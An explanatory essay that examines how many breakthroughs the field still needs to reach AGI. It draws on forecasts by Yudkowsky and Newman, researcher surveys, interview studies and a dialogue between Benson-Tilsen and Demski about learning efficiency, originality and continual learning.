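# How hard are the remaining breakthroughs toward more capable AI, and can anyone tell in advance?

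## What does it mean to say that a breakthrough remains?

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a judgement about how many new ideas the field still needs and how hard they will be to find. Some researchers believe that present methods will suffice with more computing power. Others believe that at least one discovery is missing, and they disagree about whether it is modest or on the scale of the largest past advances. This judgement greatly affects the forecast dates, because companies can schedule chip orders and data centre construction but not discoveries.

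Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked since 2001 on how to keep powerful AI from killing people, put a number on this judgement in a 2023 TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He said that nobody knows how to calculate when AI smarter than humanity will arrive, but his "wild guess" was that it would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It underlies today's large language models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

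Yudkowsky guessed that zero, one or two breakthroughs comparable to the transformer remain. This implies that companies will get everything else they need by enlarging and refining what they already have. If no breakthroughs remain, the date depends on how fast companies can build; otherwise, it depends on how long it takes to find them. Yudkowsky did not say how likely he thought each number was or how long a breakthrough takes, so his guess can't be used to predict a date.

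Yudkowsky's range has also become hard to score, because he didn't say how to measure the size of a breakthrough. In 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers. If that advance was as large as the transformer, his range has shrunk to zero or one. If it was smaller, the range may still be zero to two.

### Where the finishing line is

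A count of missing breakthroughs needs an endpoint. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Yudkowsky uses a later endpoint, AI that exceeds humanity, which most writers call superintelligence. If AGI comes no later than superintelligence, anyone who accepts his upper limit of two breakthroughs must accept the same limit for AGI.

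Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, the program that became Google Docs, set a different bar in a January 2025 essay, Newman (2025), *Are we on the brink of AGI?*. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. This definition covers cost and, on a plain reading, manual work, so a system could match people at nearly all cognitive work and still not meet it.

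The differences have grown since. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. That month Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning had shifted, and that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. So for Agüera y Arcas, no breakthroughs remain before AGI, and none have for years, while for Bach at least one presumably remains. They could give these different counts even if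 they agreed on everything Astra can and cannot do.

### What counts as a breakthrough

A breakthrough is a research advance that makes possible what more computing power and routine tuning of existing methods would not have. A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic design, as large language models built on transformers do. Some breakthroughs begin a paradigm and others improve one from within. Most accounts of how the field reached its present state include these five:

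- Deep learning (2012). Researchers in Toronto trained a neural network with many layers on more than a million labelled photographs, and it beat hand-designed programs at recognising objects so clearly that the field switched to learned methods.
- The transformer (2017). By processing the words of a passage all at once instead of one after another, it made training on vastly more text practical.
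- Training on human feedback (from 2017). People compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, which turned programs that merely continue a text into assistants that follow instructions.
- Scaling (roughly 2018 to 2023). Laboratories found that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and enlarged them accordingly.
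- Reasoning training (2024). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, to teach a model to reason step by step before answering.

Scaling fits the definition badly, since a breakthrough is supposed to be something that more computing power would not have delivered. One could still count it by arguing that the breakthrough was discovering that scale would improve results, and that the spending came afterwards. That seems fair, but it means that two people can look at the same years and disagree about whether the field had a breakthrough or showed that it did not need one.

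Other cases are also hard to classify. Newman pointed out in a footnote that gradual progress may cross some threshold, perhaps one that nobody had noticed beforehand, and abruptly change what a system can do. From outside this looks like a breakthrough, even though it involves no new technique. In the comments under his post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that fully automating AI research would probably require some qualitatively different components. But he doubted that these would have to look like more of a breakthrough than putting a language model inside an "agent loop", a program that lets the model act, see the result and act again. Most people would call the agent loop engineering rather than a breakthrough.

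*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on standard tests to billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts, who write questions and model answers aimed at the abilities being tested. Progress of this kind is distinct from both discovery and plain scaling. A forecaster who credits all of the improvement to research ideas will overestimate how fast breakthroughs come.

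These cases are difficult because the definition of a breakthrough depends on a counterfactual. To know whether reasoning training was a breakthrough, one has to know how capable the same models would have become if the same money had gone to ordinary tuning instead. Companies have little reason to pay for that experiment at full scale.

### Size, difficulty and waiting time

People who call a breakthrough "big" may mean its size, its difficulty or its waiting time. Size is how much the breakthrough improves AI once somebody has found it. Difficulty is how much research effort it takes to find. Waiting time is the number of calendar years until someone finds it, which depends on the difficulty and on how much effort the field puts in. Yudkowsky's unit measures size, which is not enough on its own to predict when a breakthrough will happen.

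Chain-of-thought prompting was easy to find and had a large effect. In 2022, Google researchers reported that a large language model solves many more arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. They did not have to retrain the model or design a new one. Capsule networks, by contrast, took years of work and produced only a small advance. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, published an early version of this design for image recognition in 2011 and a working one, with two colleagues, in 2017. It did well on handwritten digits but never displaced the ordinary networks it was meant to improve on.

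With steady effort, the waiting time is roughly the difficulty divided by the effort spent each year. Suppose an advance takes 2,000 researcher-years to find. It would then take 100 people 20 years, or 1,000 people two years. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the advance. In practice, luck also matters, and ten times as many people seldom search ten times as fast. Newman thought larger budgets and help from AI itself should shorten the wait, but saw pressure in the other direction because the field has already used up much of the data, hardware and talent that was easy to obtain, and its systems are growing more complex.

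The size and difficulty of a breakthrough also change as the rest of the field advances. Chain-of-thought prompting does little for a small model, so researchers in 2018 could have tried it and seen nothing of interest. One commenter under Newman's post made a similar point about reasoning training. He argued that a model as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would almost never reach a correct answer, and so would almost never receive a reward to learn from. He thought the method could be made to work with a billion guesses or very easy problems, but probably with much less impressive results than on GPT-4. An advance can therefore be nearly impossible to find one year and easy a few years later, even if nobody works on it in between.

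### Counting in a unit that nobody has defined

Newman's post mainly tried to list signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one, but its argument about dates rested on how often breakthroughs occur. In his slow scenario, AGI has not arrived by 2035 because overcoming AI's limits in reasoning and independent work takes further breakthroughs "on the scale of transformers and reasoning models", which come only every few years. His support for that rate was a link to a tweet by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.

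For the fast scenario, he counted the major breakthroughs in the about 22 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the expected release of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He saw "arguably" one, reasoning training. He thought AGI needed at least several more, so it should take at least twice as long again, and he had trouble imagining it before the end of 2028.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, questioned the slow scenario in the comments, asking why it would take until after 2035. Breakthroughs of that kind seemed to him to come at least every five years or so, and arguably more often, because he thought the idea of massively scaling up internet text prediction should count as one too. At one breakthrough every five years, the decade from 2025 to 2035 would bring two, so his surprise makes sense only if no more than about two are missing.

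Another commenter went further. If reasoning models are large enough to count, he argued, there had been quite a few such advances in ten years, and he listed seven:

- skip connections, around 2015, which let information bypass layers and so made very deep networks trainable
- the transformer, in 2017
- training on human feedback and the reinforcement learning methods behind it, around 2017
- the scaling hypothesis, somewhere between 2016 and 2020 "depending on the person and which paper"
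- chain of thought, in 2022
- very large mixture-of-experts models, in 2023–24, which use only part of their parameters for each word
- reasoning training, in 2024

Newman kept his view but replied that he would not defend his "vague characterization" of breakthroughs or his estimates of how many AGI needs and how often they occur. He said he had "notably not attempted to define" the term "breakthrough", and hoped somebody better qualified would try a more rigorous analysis. He added that he had meant the slow scenario to lean pessimistic, and that he cared more about which abilities were missing than about any single scale of progress.

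The exchange could lead a reader to a mistaken calculation. If two breakthroughs are missing, they would take ten years at Kokotajlo's rate of one every five years. At seven every ten years, they would take 2 ÷ 0.7, or a little under three years. AGI then seems about seven years closer only because the list of past advances is longer.

A longer list of missing breakthroughs doesn't mean that more progress is needed if the list is longer only because its items are smaller. If Kokotajlo's two advances per decade and the commenter's seven describe the same ten years of progress, then each of Kokotajlo's advances equals three and a half of the commenter's. Someone who thought two of the larger advances were missing would then have to count seven of the smaller ones as missing.

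| Unit | Found in the past ten years | Still missing | Years at the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger breakthroughs | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Smaller breakthroughs, old number kept by mistake | 7 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Smaller breakthroughs, number converted | 7 | 7 | 10 |

If *N* breakthroughs are missing and the field finds *r* of them a year, the wait is *N*/*r* years. If we count smaller advances instead, so that each old breakthrough becomes *k* new ones, we multiply both numbers by *k* and the wait doesn't change. So if someone thinks that breakthroughs come every five years and says that two remain, we can restate their claim without the word "breakthrough", by saying that AI has about as far to go as it came in the past decade and will cover that distance at about the same pace.

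The commenter has a reply, because he did not present his seven advances as smaller. Newman had put transformers and reasoning models on the same scale, and the commenter listed advances that qualify if reasoning models do. If all seven really match the kind of advance that Newman said was missing, the faster rate of 0.7 a year needs no adjustment. Newman expected that reaching AGI within three or four years would take at least one advance a year on a par with reasoning models, or at least three or four in total. At 0.7 a year, three or four advances would take between four and six years, which from early 2025 points to 2029 or 2030. For 2035 to pass without AGI at that rate, more than seven advances would have to be missing, which is more than Newman claimed.

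His own count for the fast scenario, one breakthrough in 22 months, is equivalent to between five and six a decade, fairly close to the commenter's seven. The slow scenario's "every few years" is the odd figure. The two men mostly disagree about whether skip connections or a very large mixture-of-experts model did as much for AI as the transformer did. A longer list cannot settle that without a way to measure the advances, which nobody in the thread tried to do.

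## How do researchers divide when asked what is still missing?

Newman and his commenters were a handful of people arguing under one post. Larger groups have answered similar questions since 2020, but they were usually asked whether present methods are enough or when AGI will arrive, and hardly ever how many breakthroughs are missing.

### Counting insights in 2020

The most direct attempt at a count came in November 2020, on an online forum whose members discuss the risks of advanced AI. The organisers of a prediction thread invited readers to put a probability on each of three statements about how AGI would arrive:

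- from deep learning with small variations, without any further insight on the level of deep learning itself
- from one to three more insights on that level
- only after more than three

Judging by the comments, many readers expected the field to need more insights. One commenter was surprised, because deep learning seemed like a very big deal, and could only suppose that the others disagreed.

Another commenter asked what an insight on that level would look like, giving as past examples the mathematical model of a single artificial neuron and the invention of reinforcement learning. Future ones might include a full simulation of the brain or a replacement for backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters after each error. A cure for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) would be a major advance but a smaller one. The commenter asked whether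 people who chose "more than three" thought that many smaller advances would not add up to AGI, or that particular large ones were indispensable. A respondent's choice among the three statements doesn't show which of these views they hold.

Deep learning is also a much larger unit than the transformer, which is one design within it. The organisers' example of a small variation was a later GPT model combined with reinforcement learning and more scaling. OpenAI built roughly that four years later when it introduced reasoning training. By the thread's standard, this involved no new insight. Someone who thinks AGI needs two more advances of that kind would therefore answer "two" to Newman's question and "none" to the thread's.

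Readers could also see who had predicted what before entering their own numbers, and one mentioned trying not to be swayed. The answers were therefore not independent, and they came from people who had chosen to spend time on a forum about AI risk.

### Whether current methods are enough

The most widely reported survey result comes from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who took part, about two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

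This result doesn't show how large the missing piece is. People who agree with Yudkowsky that AGI may need two more breakthroughs could answer "unlikely", and so could people who think AGI is centuries away. Someone who thinks the field needs one modest addition, no more impressive than the agent loop, might also give that answer, because the addition wouldn't count as scaling. The answer doesn't rule out scaling either, since a respondent who gave it a 30% chance would probably still choose "unlikely".

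"Current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was at work, so some respondents may have counted reasoning training as a current approach, and others may have been thinking of larger versions of GPT-4.

It is unclear how many people the 76% represents, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). The 76% would be about 112 people if only 31% answered the AGI question, and 361 if everyone did.

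Press coverage changed the finding further. *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) reported in its headline that 76% of researchers called AGI an "unrealistic goal", although AAAI had asked only about one way of reaching it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

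The survey's questions on reasoning also suggest what respondents thought was missing. Among those who answered them, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. Symbolic methods are older than deep learning, so these respondents may have had in mind combining two known families of methods rather than discovering a new one. That could still be very hard, since researchers have been trying to do it for years. In the same survey, 76.9% of respondents rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important.

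In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked researchers whether AGI needs a breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the survey, gives answers from 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires a system to do nearly all cognitive work.

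The fall in the share of doubters from 76% to 52% between the two surveys is poor evidence that researchers grew more confident in current methods, although they may have. Cybernews asked about a "fundamental" breakthrough, so people who expect to need only modest new ideas could have joined the doubters in 2025 but not in 2026. It also offered "might be sufficient" as an answer. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

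The table shows how people with different beliefs would probably answer each question.

| What the person thinks AGI needs | 2020 thread | AAAI | Cybernews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only more computing power and data | Small variations | Likely | Current methods suffice |
| A few modest new ideas | Small variations | Unlikely | Current methods might suffice |
| Two breakthroughs the size of the transformer | Small variations, or one to three insights | Unlikely | Fundamental breakthrough |
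| Five breakthroughs the size of deep learning | More than three insights | Unlikely | Fundamental breakthrough |

Researchers who believe a breakthrough is missing also don't always expect AGI to be far off. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and another 19.4% within three to five. Together these are 68 of the 103 respondents. Since 54 respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 must be in both groups. Some of them may expect the breakthrough to come soon. Others may have given inconsistent answers, such as saying both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough.

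### Surveys that ask for a date

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the latest survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after screening.

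The main question on timing was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. The earlier date could mean that researchers now think fewer breakthroughs are missing, but it could equally mean that they think just as many are missing and expect the field to find them faster.

The wording made a much larger difference than the extra year. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply. The two dates ought to be close, since such a machine should be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. If phrasing can shift researchers' answers by half a century, it could easily shift their answers to a question about "breakthroughs"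 too.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel of AI experts, economists and successful forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's round from April and May 2026. Panelists again answered questions about dates and effects, including when a scenario of rapid AI progress would come about and how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years.

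Panel members also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations may well include opinions about missing advances. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) analyses 1.7 million words of them to identify the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts. It also attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between them. A survey where each person picks one answer, like the one by Cybernews, records only the disagreement, because a researcher who is 55% confident that a breakthrough is needed counts the same as one who is certain.

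The panel's results have also been easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid-progress scenario fitted best, but it reported the answer, 23%, as though it were an ordinary probability. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will. The institute changed its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

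### Company researchers and academics

Interviews reveal more about why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

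The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, not AGI. A researcher might expect present methods to produce automated researchers, which would then have to discover whatever else AGI requires. The interviewers told participants that they meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. That definition is loose enough to include a good coding assistant, so participants may have had quite different systems in mind.

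Participants disagreed about whether the path to such systems is already clear or large obstacles remain, which one participant described as a "quantum leap". Most company researchers saw a clear path through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. Former company researchers had mixed views, while most participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry expected major obstacles.

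The individual answers fit this pattern less neatly. The person who spoke of a "quantum leap" worked at a frontier company. Field and colleagues illustrate the clear-path view with a professor who described a vast automated search through the choices involved in building a model and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. For the opposing view, they quote a PhD student who doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-changing ideas. But the same student expected AI to find substantially more efficient ways to train models within a year or two.

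Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. Many called the missing ability creativity. Two thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the challenge was telling good ones from bad ones. Computing power was the most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, and a shortage of data was raised in five. Either constraint can slow progress even if no research idea is missing, so an obstacle named in these interviews is not always a missing breakthrough.

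The gap between companies and universities is less certain because of how the team classified the answers. For the figures that compare groups, they gave the anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and had it assign each participant to a category. Anthropic's own researchers were eligible to take part. More importantly, the team's published example prompt, which is for a different question, includes the participant's type of organisation. If the prompt about obstacles did too, the affiliation may have influenced how Claude classified unclear answers, which would exaggerate the difference between groups. Field developed the study's other categories alone, so there is no second person's reading to compare with his.

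The sample was small and far from random. The team invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal connections or recommendations from other participants, and the team invited some of the rest because they had already written about AI that improves itself. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so seven company researchers who agree may not have reached their views independently. AI Impacts, by contrast, thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because it finds people through their publications and those companies now publish less. AAAI's sample was mostly academic too, which may be one reason it contained so many doubters.

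Employers' interests can also influence the answers. Frontier companies depend on investors, and some participants thought this encourages them to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics face the opposite pressure. One participant said that anyone who raises the idea of self-improving AI at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. Companies also attract researchers who already believe in rapid progress, so the two groups would probably differ even if employers had no influence on their views.

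Company researchers may still know something that others don't. One former employee said that people inside the companies remember the objections from two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". They also see results before publication. These are good reasons to take their view of the next year or two seriously, but overcoming past obstacles does not prove that the remaining ones are similar. Their view is more persuasive when people without a stake in the companies share it, as the professor who saw no obstacle did.

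## Are the remaining advances smaller or larger than past ones?

Surveys show that researchers disagree about what is missing, but give them little space to explain why. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski explain their views at length in a written dialogue from July 2025, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Both have done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Both think companies should stop trying to build AGI, but they disagree about how close the companies are to building it.

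Demski started at a 50 to 60% probability that superintelligence would arrive by about 2030, and by the end he had dropped to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by about 2030 at less than 4%. The percentages are less useful than the arguments behind them, since Demski admitted that his estimates tended to follow whoever he had talked to last, lengthening to decades after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and shortening to a few years after he talked with Kokotajlo.

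Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think, and that a computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as "piles of steel aren't randomly bridges". He saw no strong evidence that today's systems contain most of them. Without such evidence, he argued, a forecaster should spread the probability of general intelligence arriving over a long period.

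Demski agreed that some ideas were missing but thought they would be much easier to find. He objected that, by the same argument, a bridge would be a long way off even where engineers were trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen granted that having builders makes a bridge more likely, but said you would want to have seen the core elements work before predicting one within a few years. Much of their disagreement is about whether today's language models count as a demonstration of this kind.

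### Do present methods keep closing the gaps?

Demski first argued from the trend in the quality of models' writing. He rated GPT-1, from 2018, at about elementary school level, GPT-3 at high school level, and Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at graduate level in every subject. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress leveled off just at human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

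He then rebuilt it around the training methods. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written a great deal about. Training on human feedback raises that limit, since people can often recognise a better answer than they would have written themselves. Reasoning training raises it again, because a computer can check many answers without human input, including ones people couldn't produce. OpenAI introduced the first change with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the second in September 2024. Demski took this as a sign that the companies would change their methods again when the current ones stopped producing gains.

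He thought a later method might approach what he called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know. No human expert is close to that, and a system that reached it could be dangerous even if it never had an original idea.

Demski had compared AI to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent rise came from the opening of another dam upstream, the stock of human writing, and that this dam was now fully open. He also imagined a forecaster who sees carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but it took several other technologies.

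The horse example shows a weakness in any argument from the trend. Human feedback and reasoning training were themselves new ideas, and they are part of why the curve kept rising. A steady curve is therefore good evidence that researchers have been finding the ideas they needed, but much weaker evidence that they no longer need new ones.

Past lists of the remaining gaps have also turned out to be incomplete. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. AI has made great progress on general understanding, learning from a few examples in a prompt, and reasoning, which people had thought were the last obstacles, but most knowledge work still needs people. Patel concluded that there is more to intelligence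 and labour than he had realised. Benson-Tilsen calls this the "missing update". When a program does something that seemed to require general intelligence, it shows both that the program is more capable and that the task requires less general intelligence than people expected.

The record supports both sides, because the gaps people named mostly closed, but closing them was not enough. Someone who counts two gaps today has some reason to think that both will close, and also that there are others they haven't counted.

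### What has happened to the bear case

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, argued in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He thought the models could solve only problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and problems very similar to those. This would explain why a model can do one task but fail at another that would be just as easy for any person who could do the first. He also cited the amount of help models needed as evidence, writing that if they had any real autonomy, the simplest agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out.

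Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and he expected the pattern to continue through GPT-6. But he wrote that if AI "solved" mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. In the comments, he gave about a 20% chance that somebody could assemble a self-improving system out of language models.

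OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, collects the results. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. Days later, the company put forward a proof of a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, which mathematicians had yet to check.

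Astra also took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar games and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, according to the AGI Society, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models succeed only on problems close to ones they have already seen. A sceptic can still ask how much OpenAI practised on similar games, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But Ruthenis's forecast of small, forgettable improvements looks wrong, especially in mathematics, where he had said a surprise would count most against him.

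Breakthroughs may still have been missing in 2025. Asked what was new in Astra in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman declined to discuss its architecture but said it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also made a discovery as big as reasoning training along the way and kept it secret. If it did, a breakthrough was missing in 2025 and OpenAI found it. If Astra is just a larger version of its predecessors, it is strong evidence against Ruthenis's view.

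### Learning from few examples

Language models need far more text than any person reads. Benson-Tilsen treated this as a sign that they lack some of the ideas behind human learning. He predicted that in the next few years, no language model trained on 300 times less data than the leading models of 2025 would match them. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less, since he had in mind about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40.

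Demski once held a similar view but gave it up after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, transformer-based models reached about the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed and asked, "so it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski replied that the teams had small budgets. His old theory was that transformers can't represent human concepts and have to memorise cases instead, and he said it would have ruled out even this result. He thought companies had neglected data efficiency because other improvements were easier.

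BabyLM refutes the strongest form of the pessimistic claim. It is much weaker evidence on the more important question of whether the same tricks would take a model from GPT-2's level to GPT-4's using only as much text as a human encounters. Demski was also optimistic because larger models learn more from each example. He compared current models to a parrot trained on the whole internet, whose limits might come from the size of its brain. That could be right, but it is still a hope about what scale will do, rather than an established result.

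Patel thinks this weakness explains why AI has not replaced more workers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that a laboratory doesn't have to collect a dataset and train a new model each time a human employee faces a small new task, and that most jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, many specific to one employer.

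The same applies to robots. People can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for plenty of useful work. But the software learns so slowly that companies have to record laundry folding and dish handling in a thousand homes. If Patel is right, one advance in learning efficiency would close what look like hundreds of separate gaps. It would be a large advance, though we can't tell from this argument how hard it would be to find.

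### Coming up with new ideas

Benson-Tilsen gave most weight to "originariness", his term for a learner producing an idea itself, even if someone else had it first. A child forms the concept of a chair largely on her own and attaches the word to it later, while a language model picks up the concept from people who already had it.

Demski thought models had a little of this ability. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this was the unimportant part, since the model had only attached a new name to a concept it already had. Demski worried that people could always reply this way, calling whatever AI has done unoriginal in retrospect and treating whatever it can't yet do as fundamental.

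He conceded, however, that although he could have long, accurate conversations with a model about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the material in a slightly new way. He attributed this partly to training that rewards a confident answer over an admission of ignorance. That explanation suggests that better training methods could narrow the gap, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks the model lacks something that produces new ideas, and that nobody knows how to build it.

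Benson-Tilsen had two reasons for thinking that present training won't supply it. The first is that mathematicians publish their results but leave out nearly all of the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them, so a model trained on their papers gets almost no data on how they made their discoveries. The second is that training rewards results over too short a period. Evolution selected brains by how well they worked over a whole life, so a genetic change that slowly builds a better mind over 20 years could spread. A company rewards its model for finishing short tasks, and its researchers test their ideas in small training runs, which are a poor way to detect benefits that take a long time to appear.

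Demski agreed with the point about timescales but expected models to develop the missing habits themselves. He argued that a model that practises proving theorems must eventually invent new abstractions as it works, because it can't keep improving otherwise. It then wouldn't matter that mathematicians never wrote their thinking down.

The proposed Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence so far. If it holds up, it would be very hard to describe as recombined textbook knowledge. Benson-Tilsen predicted in 2025 that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own within the next few years. He also made the narrower prediction that they wouldn't come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. A proof can be long and clever without introducing such concepts. Mathematicians who work through this one will be able to tell whether it does, and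 how much of the direction came from people.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning lasting skills from experience after deployment. In a June essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called its absence the main reason companies struggled to get humanlike work out of language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts or pick out clips for his podcast, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor would have started at about that level too, but would have improved every week, while the model never improved.

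Patel compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play, fails and is sent home, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read before trying. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Models do learn a user's taste within a session, but they lose it when the session ends. When a coding assistant compresses its history into a summary to save space, it will sometimes undo an improvement it made an hour earlier, because the summary left out the reason for it.

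Patel saw "no obvious way" to build this kind of learning into current models, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who doubted in Newman's comments that the missing parts would look like breakthroughs, thought Patel was treating a difference of degree as one of kind. He argued that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning can do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He added that something other than on-the-job learning holds models back on most useful tasks.

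By December Patel expected the change to come in stages. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning during 2026, that it would be real progress, and that matching people might take another five to ten years. He also pointed out that companies were paying for elaborate practice environments to teach their models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be pointless if those models were about to learn such things on the job.

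The companies' partial answer is that it's cheaper to teach a model Excel once than to have every copy learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for knowledge specific to one firm, which he thinks people underrate.

By September 2026, a form of note-taking was working. Brockman told Stratechery that letting models write things down in a scratchpad had gone further than was "almost reasonable", although two years earlier people at OpenAI would have said that models needed very long contexts instead. He said that whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or in notes is a detail, so long as it adapts to the user. He also said that many of the written instructions OpenAI had built up during the year to teach its models how to do things now made Astra perform worse, which he attributed to Astra generalising better. Brockman is OpenAI's president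 and was describing his own company's product, but if he is right, at least some of the hand-taught skills that Patel found so telling have become unnecessary.

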